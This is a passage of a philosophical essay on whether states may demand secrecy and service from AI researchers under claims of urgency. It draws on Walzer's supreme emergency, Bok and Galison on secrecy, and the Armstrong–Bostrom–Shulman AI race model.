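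Walzer's example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. Germany had beaten France, and Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer concludes, with obvious discomfort, that bombing cities was defensible then. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Churchill said that there were now other ways of winning. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that, and Walzer thinks those deaths had no moral justification.

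A government doesn't need a supreme emergency to ask a physicist to keep quiet, since silence is much less serious than killing. But Walzer's two tests, how serious a danger is and how close it is, are still useful because the urgency argument tends to merge them. Premise 6, that great harm would follow if the rival got there first, concerns seriousness, while premise 8, that there is no time to check, concerns closeness. Walzer observes that people at war rarely agree on how serious a danger is, so they often argue from closeness alone. For example, an official who says that China is three months behind has addressed closeness but not what China would do if it caught up.

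In Walzer's account, people's rights remain in force even when a leader overrides them in a real supreme emergency, and the leader bears the guilt of violating them. By the same reasoning, a government might be justified in confining a scientist to a secret site, but it would not follow that the scientist had a duty to give up his freedom.

Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, objects that the exception contradicts the rest of Walzer's theory. The theory is based on rights, but the exception relies on the utilitarian calculation that Walzer criticises elsewhere. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that the exception is tightly limited and fits the value that Walzer places on political communities. Bellamy's worry seems more serious for AI than for bombing, because anyone who believes that superintelligence could decide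 the future of humanity can claim that billions of lives are at stake, and almost any demand on a few hundred researchers then looks small by comparison.

### Who declares the emergency

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill, who used it early in the war to argue for mining neutral Norway's coastal waters to cut off Germany's iron ore. Walzer thinks there was no such emergency yet, because the Allied armies had not fought a battle and the British hoped for a quick victory. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, whose agents had followed months of British discussion, invaded Norway the next day and kept its supply of ore for the rest of the war. Churchill's estimate of the ore's importance was honest, and Hitler shared it, but Churchill was judging the urgency of a plan he already wanted to carry out.

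A government that makes demands on researchers is in the same position. It decides whether there is an emergency, often using evidence that only it holds, and it gains money and obedience if it decides there is one. Walzer recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric", but this is difficult for a researcher whose clearance covers only one part of the programme.

The government can answer that somebody has to decide and that a country under attack can't wait for a court. This is a good reason to let officials act first, but not to prevent anyone from checking later or to treat the officials' announcement as proof in the meantime.

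Officials may also cite a danger that their own policy has helped to create. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as a way to avoid a greater slaughter. Walzer replies that the Americans were themselves threatening that slaughter by firebombing Japanese cities and refusing to negotiate. He thinks they should have tried negotiation first. If American officials now say they must race because China is speeding up, it is fair to ask how much China is responding to American plans, and whether anyone has tried to negotiate.

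Emergencies are also easier to declare than to end. Walzer says that the atomic scientists' emergency ended in November 1944, when they learned how little progress Germany had made, but by then other people controlled the programme. In the 1970s he wrote that nuclear deterrence had turned supreme emergency into "a permanent condition". An exception that never lapses is a new rule, and a government should defend it as one. If a government wants sacrifices because of an emergency, it should at least be able to describe what would end those sacrifices.

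### Bok's test for state secrets

The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote *Secrets* after a book on lying. According to Kirkus Reviews (1982), she presumed that lying was wrong but treated secrecy as ambiguous. She wrote that secret practices "protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others" and "tend to spread and invite abuse". She started from a presumption of equality, so if some people may keep a kind of secret, everyone may, unless there is a special reason for a difference. She was much more suspicious of secrecy among the powerful, because the people affected by their decisions cannot hold them to account.

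Bok accepted that states and armies need some secrets. According to *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a review of her book, she held that officials may keep a secret only if they publicly defend their reasons for keeping that kind of information secret. The sailing date of a troopship easily meets this condition, as do the questions used to test whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. An unpublished rule about which models the government will test does not meet it, and neither does a list of people barred from travelling that is based on unpublished criteria.

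Bok's test has a weakness, because stating the reason for secrecy can sometimes reveal the secret, as it would have when the NSA objected to papers on codes. Officials can still publicly defend keeping that general category of information secret and show the details to someone independent. This is less than Bok wanted, but it gives a researcher much more than being told that the reasons are classified.

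Bok (1985), in *Secrets and Deception*, argues that nations hide things and arm themselves out of distrust, which is often reasonable, and that this makes their adversaries more distrustful. The cryptographer Martin Hellman wrote in Newsday's *Military Secrecy Threatens the Peace in This Nuclear Age* (1985) that secrecy is useful to a country that hopes to win a war and harmful to one that is trying to prevent it. For AI, anyone defending premise 4 of the secrecy argument, that the benefits outweigh the harms, therefore has to count the agreements that secrecy makes harder to reach.

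### How classification spreads

Someone who agrees to keep one secret may end up keeping a great many. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) shows how this happens in the United States, where a document that draws on classified material takes on the highest classification of its sources. In 2001, about 4,100 officials had the authority to classify information in the first place, and they used it 260,678 times. People classified material nearly 33 million more times that year because it drew on classified sources, or about 126 times for each original decision. Galison, a historian of science, estimates that this came to some 330 million pages, while all of Harvard's libraries added about 60 million.

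The cost has probably grown since then. Galison gives $5.5 billion for 2001, and a Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, gives roughly $20 billion a year, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

Galison thinks secrecy spreads because of a mistaken idea of knowledge. Officials try to remove dangerous facts one at a time, as if each stood alone. But a physicist can often work out a missing number from the theory around it, a piece of equipment or even a price. (The cost of highly enriched uranium was secret until 1955.) Officials therefore classify related facts as well, and then the facts related to those. Eventually they classify so much that industry complains and staff stop taking the rules seriously. Officials then go back to protecting single facts, which people can again work out. Galison sees no stable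 point between these two approaches.

He does show that the amount of classified material can shrink. Of about 1.6 billion older pages with historical value, the government had released 1.1 billion over twenty years. He credits this mainly to companies that wanted to use the information, and less to scientists, historians or citizens. A researcher who thinks a secrecy rule goes too far is therefore unlikely to change it just by objecting.

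Galison also describes how people who classify information distinguish "subjective" from "objective" secrets. Subjective secrets, such as the hour of a parachute drop, are brief and arbitrary and soon lose their value. Anyone with the right equipment can find objective secrets, such as the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases. Methods of training AI are mostly objective in this sense. Model weights are a mixed case, because a rival can't deduce them but can train a model of its own. Premise 2, that the rival would not soon reach the knowledge alone, is hard to defend for an objective secret, and a promise of lifelong silence about one will often outlast the secret.

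### A model of the race

The urgency argument assumes that hurrying makes a country safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which hurrying creates the danger.

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

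Suppose there are two teams and both know that one leads by an amount Δ, which is smaller than *e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. Armstrong and colleagues give the answer as *s* = Δ/*e*. To see why, consider when the follower would gain by cutting its own precautions:

- If the follower lets the leader win at safety level *s*, it scores *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and scores almost *s* − Δ.
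- Overtaking therefore pays when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than Δ/*e*.

If the leader sets its safety level above Δ/*e*, the follower has a reason to cut safety and overtake. If the leader sets it lower, it takes extra risk when it would have won anyway, so it chooses Δ/*e*. With enmity *e* = 1 and a lead Δ of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 0.4. If enmity fell to 0.75, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would halve to 0.2.

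Armstrong and colleagues assume here that the teams know the true lead. Simple arithmetic extends their model to a leader that misjudges it, though this is not one of their results. Suppose that *e* = 1 and the true lead is still 0.6, but the leader believes it is only 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.1 and wins, with a 0.9 risk of disaster. Had it known its true lead, it would still have won, with a risk of only 0.4.

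Overconfidence is dangerous too. A leader who believed the lead was 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.9. A follower who knew the truth could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for a disaster risk of just over 0.7. A government therefore has good reason to want accurate intelligence about its rivals. But in this model, racing on weak evidence can't be defended on the common ground that it is better to be safe than sorry. Americans who feared a missile gap mainly wasted money and provoked the other side, whereas a leader who makes the same mistake in a race like this one cuts safety.

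### What the teams know

The model also provides an argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities that could each lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give an average risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, about 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions sharply, whereas a team that knows nothing gains too little from a small cut to justify the risk. When enmity is low and skill matters little, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only about itself, but complete ignorance is still safest.

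This supports keeping quiet about how capable a system is. It gives much less support to the secrecy governments usually want, in which they hide their own progress while their spies measure the rival's. It isn't an argument for false beliefs either, since teams without information know they are guessing, while the leader in the example above is confident and wrong. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need.

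These conclusions depend on strong assumptions that the first powerful AI settles everything, every precaution slows a team by the same amount, all teams feel equal enmity, and their capabilities are independent, which leaves out spying and copying. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that a team may need some safety just to make its system work. If so, cutting precautions would gain less than the model predicts. The model also treats each team as a single player, with no staff who might object, so it shows which beliefs are dangerous for the people giving orders to hold, but can't directly show what a researcher ought to do.

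### The harm done by talk of a race

In the model, a team becomes less safe if it grows more hostile to its rival or thinks its own lead is smaller. Politicians' speeches can have both effects. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful debate about AI look like a delay and can persuade other countries to start racing. A real race would then encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and the winner might hold a dangerous amount of power. They wanted AI researchers to challenge this language and to describe AI as something countries could develop together for the common good.

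*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains why a change in belief could have such sudden effects. It compares AGI to a plane approaching a runway. Before the runway, scientists lack basic ideas, and more money can't produce them quickly. The paper suggests that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935. On the runway, the remaining problems are clear enough to divide among thousands of engineers, and a huge state project could finish in a few years. Once governments think they have reached that point, each has a strong reason to abandon cooperation before the others do.

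Governments may be wrong about this, as Levin and Maas say DARPA was in 1983. Their estimate of where AI stood in 2020 is out of date, but their question bears directly on premise 7, that the state's demands would speed up the programme enough to matter. A researcher can often judge better than a minister whether more people and longer hours would help.

The obvious reply to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh is that some rivals are real, and restraint can mean losing to them. The race model can illustrate this too. Suppose *e* = 1, the true lead is only 0.1, and the leading team's researchers refuse to work at a safety level below 0.5. The follower can cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win. The risk of disaster falls from 0.9 to about 0.6, so the world is safer, but if there is no disaster, the rival gets the AI. A government that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster will think its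 researchers have given up its only chance of a good outcome.

If the researchers on both sides refuse to go below 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6 and still win, and the risk falls to 0.4. Researchers therefore have a reason to want a rule that also binds their rivals, and to be less enthusiastic about one laboratory refusing alone. Whether refusing alone is wrong still depends on whether the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Most people would rather live under a foreign power's safe AI than die in an accident caused by their own government's AI.

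### Agreeing to work without knowing what it is for

Many people in secret programmes agreed to the conditions before they knew what the work was. The value of such consent is hard to assess. Bok rejected social science experiments on people who don't understand what they are taking part in, such as Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, whose volunteers wrongly believed they were giving someone electric shocks. Recruits to a secret laboratory are better off than Milgram's volunteers because they know they aren't being told everything. They are more like patients in a drug trial who agree not to be told which pill they are taking, but those patients can leave at any time. Blind consent seems acceptable when recruits can also withdraw once they learn what they have joined.

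The purpose can also change. The historian Hamblin (2016), in *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military*, notes that the makers of the atomic bomb typically said they had wanted to deter Hitler, which he calls "the gold standard" of ethical justifications. That justification does not fit what happened, because the United States used the bombs on Japan. Hamblin adds that after the war many scientists denied responsibility for what other people did with their research. It is difficult to hold both positions, because if the danger from Hitler made it right to join, then the purpose of the work matters, and it still matters when that purpose is gone.

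After such a change, a promise of silence still binds more strongly than a promise to work. A bomb design is just as dangerous after its makers have lost faith in the project, and other people have relied on their discretion. Rotblat was therefore consistent when he left Los Alamos and told no one how to build a bomb.

Some researchers never agree to secrecy. Galison describes how the US government leaves new methods of separating isotopes unclassified until they have a "reasonable potential" to produce useful quantities of bomb material. It wants universities and companies to develop the methods, but restricts the methods once they succeed. The government can fairly ask a scientist in that position to stop publishing if the danger is real. But it can't say that she agreed to the restriction, so it has to justify it by the danger alone, and arguably owes her compensation.

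### "Someone else would do it"

People who consider refusing often hear that it would make no difference. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, could get a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the results count, George should clearly take the job. Williams thought this reasoning missed something important, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George's convictions should not simply be weighed along with the other consequences.

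Solzhenitsyn said something similar in his Nobel lecture, that lies may rule the world, but not with his help. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in a 1975 paper on the excuse that "it makes no difference", was wary of this principle because it can put a person's moral purity ahead of other people's lives. Nerzhin's refusal to work on codes is open to that criticism, although he is the one who suffers for it.

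The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is also often false. It is most convincing for work that many people can do. A scarce specialist's departure may delay the programme by months, and her replacement may be less able to notice that something is wrong. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence, and calls the belief that technology can't be stopped a "gospel", but this overstates what any one scientist can do. In Lem's novel, Hogarth hides a dangerous result without knowing that a second team could find it anyway. But people can also refuse together, and then there is no longer someone else ready to take each job.

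The claim weakens the government's position more than that of the researcher who refuses. If someone else would do the work just as well, the programme doesn't need her, and premise 7 fails in her case. If nobody else could do it, her refusal would make a difference. An official therefore can't consistently tell her both that she is indispensable and that refusing is pointless.

### Fellow citizens and the right to leave

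One way out of this difficulty is to appeal to fairness. A single person's taxes make almost no difference to a state, but most people think everyone who benefits from the state should pay a share. Researchers are protected by their country's defences, and public money paid for much of their training. They may therefore owe their country something, even if it could manage without them.

The argument has force, but only if the public has asked for the sacrifice. According to an essay in the Claremont Review of Books, national security requires some secrecy, but a government based on consent endangers its legitimacy if it withholds what people need to judge it. When General Groves kept the bomb secret from Congress, his scientists could not know whether their fellow citizens wanted it. Fairness doesn't explain why a government should burden some citizens because of their talent, without a law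 that sets out the terms. The argument also applies less clearly to foreign researchers, who may have conflicting obligations at home. An AI disaster could cross borders, so a researcher has duties to people outside her country too.

Even if researchers owe their fellow citizens silence, they don't necessarily have a duty to stay in the programme. Trade secret law already separates the two duties, since it lets former employees use their general skills and knowledge elsewhere as long as they don't use the employer's special secrets. Galison explains that Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, complained that there were no principles on which to base classification and looked to trade secret law for some.

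A government that stops someone from leaving to protect secrets must believe that she would break her promise of secrecy or that a foreign state would force her to, and it should have evidence about her in particular. If it instead wants to keep her skills from a rival, it is treating those skills as state property, which goes much further than protecting secrets. Urgency can justify more modest limits. For example, someone who runs the only safety test on a model should finish it or hand it over properly before she leaves.

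### For and against a duty to serve

The case for a duty to serve is strongest in a situation like this one. A murderous regime is a few months from having an AI system that could disable its neighbours' defences. Only a dozen people know how to protect against it, and one of them would rather do something else. A committee of parliament has seen the evidence, including the parts that conflict with the rest, and has agreed that there is no gentler option. The work will last two years, and the staff can report dangers to someone outside the programme.

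It is hard to argue that the engineer may simply decline. Most people think that the only person who can save many lives ought to do so if the sacrifice is bearable. Walzer counts the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values. Democracies have conscripted young people with no special skills and sent them to die, so it would be strange if a well-paid engineer could never have a duty to work for two years in a guarded office.

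This case is persuasive almost entirely because other people have tested the evidence, looked for alternatives and set a limit. Officials who argue from secrecy and urgency, however, typically say that such checks are impossible because the evidence is too sensitive and the time too short. The more they rely on those two reasons, the less support they can offer for the claim that the duty exists.

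Researchers in rival countries will hear the same argument. If a claim of urgency obliges an engineer in California to obey, it also obliges one in Beijing, and if both obey, they produce the race that each government cited. An American can reply that a democracy deserves more loyalty than a dictatorship. This may well be right, but then the duty depends on how accountable the government is, and an unexplained demand for obedience is a poor sign of accountability. Helping officials hurry also adds to the danger if their country's lead is larger than they believe, as it was in 1944 and 1961.

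The case against such a duty therefore seems stronger whenever nobody independent has checked the claim, which is most of the time. It is weaker against a duty to keep quiet about a particular dangerous fact. Keeping quiet is a small burden on the researcher and doesn't speed up anyone's programme, and she needn't rely on an official's word if she can see the danger herself. A chemist who discovers an easy way to make a nerve agent shouldn't publish it, even if her country has no rivals.
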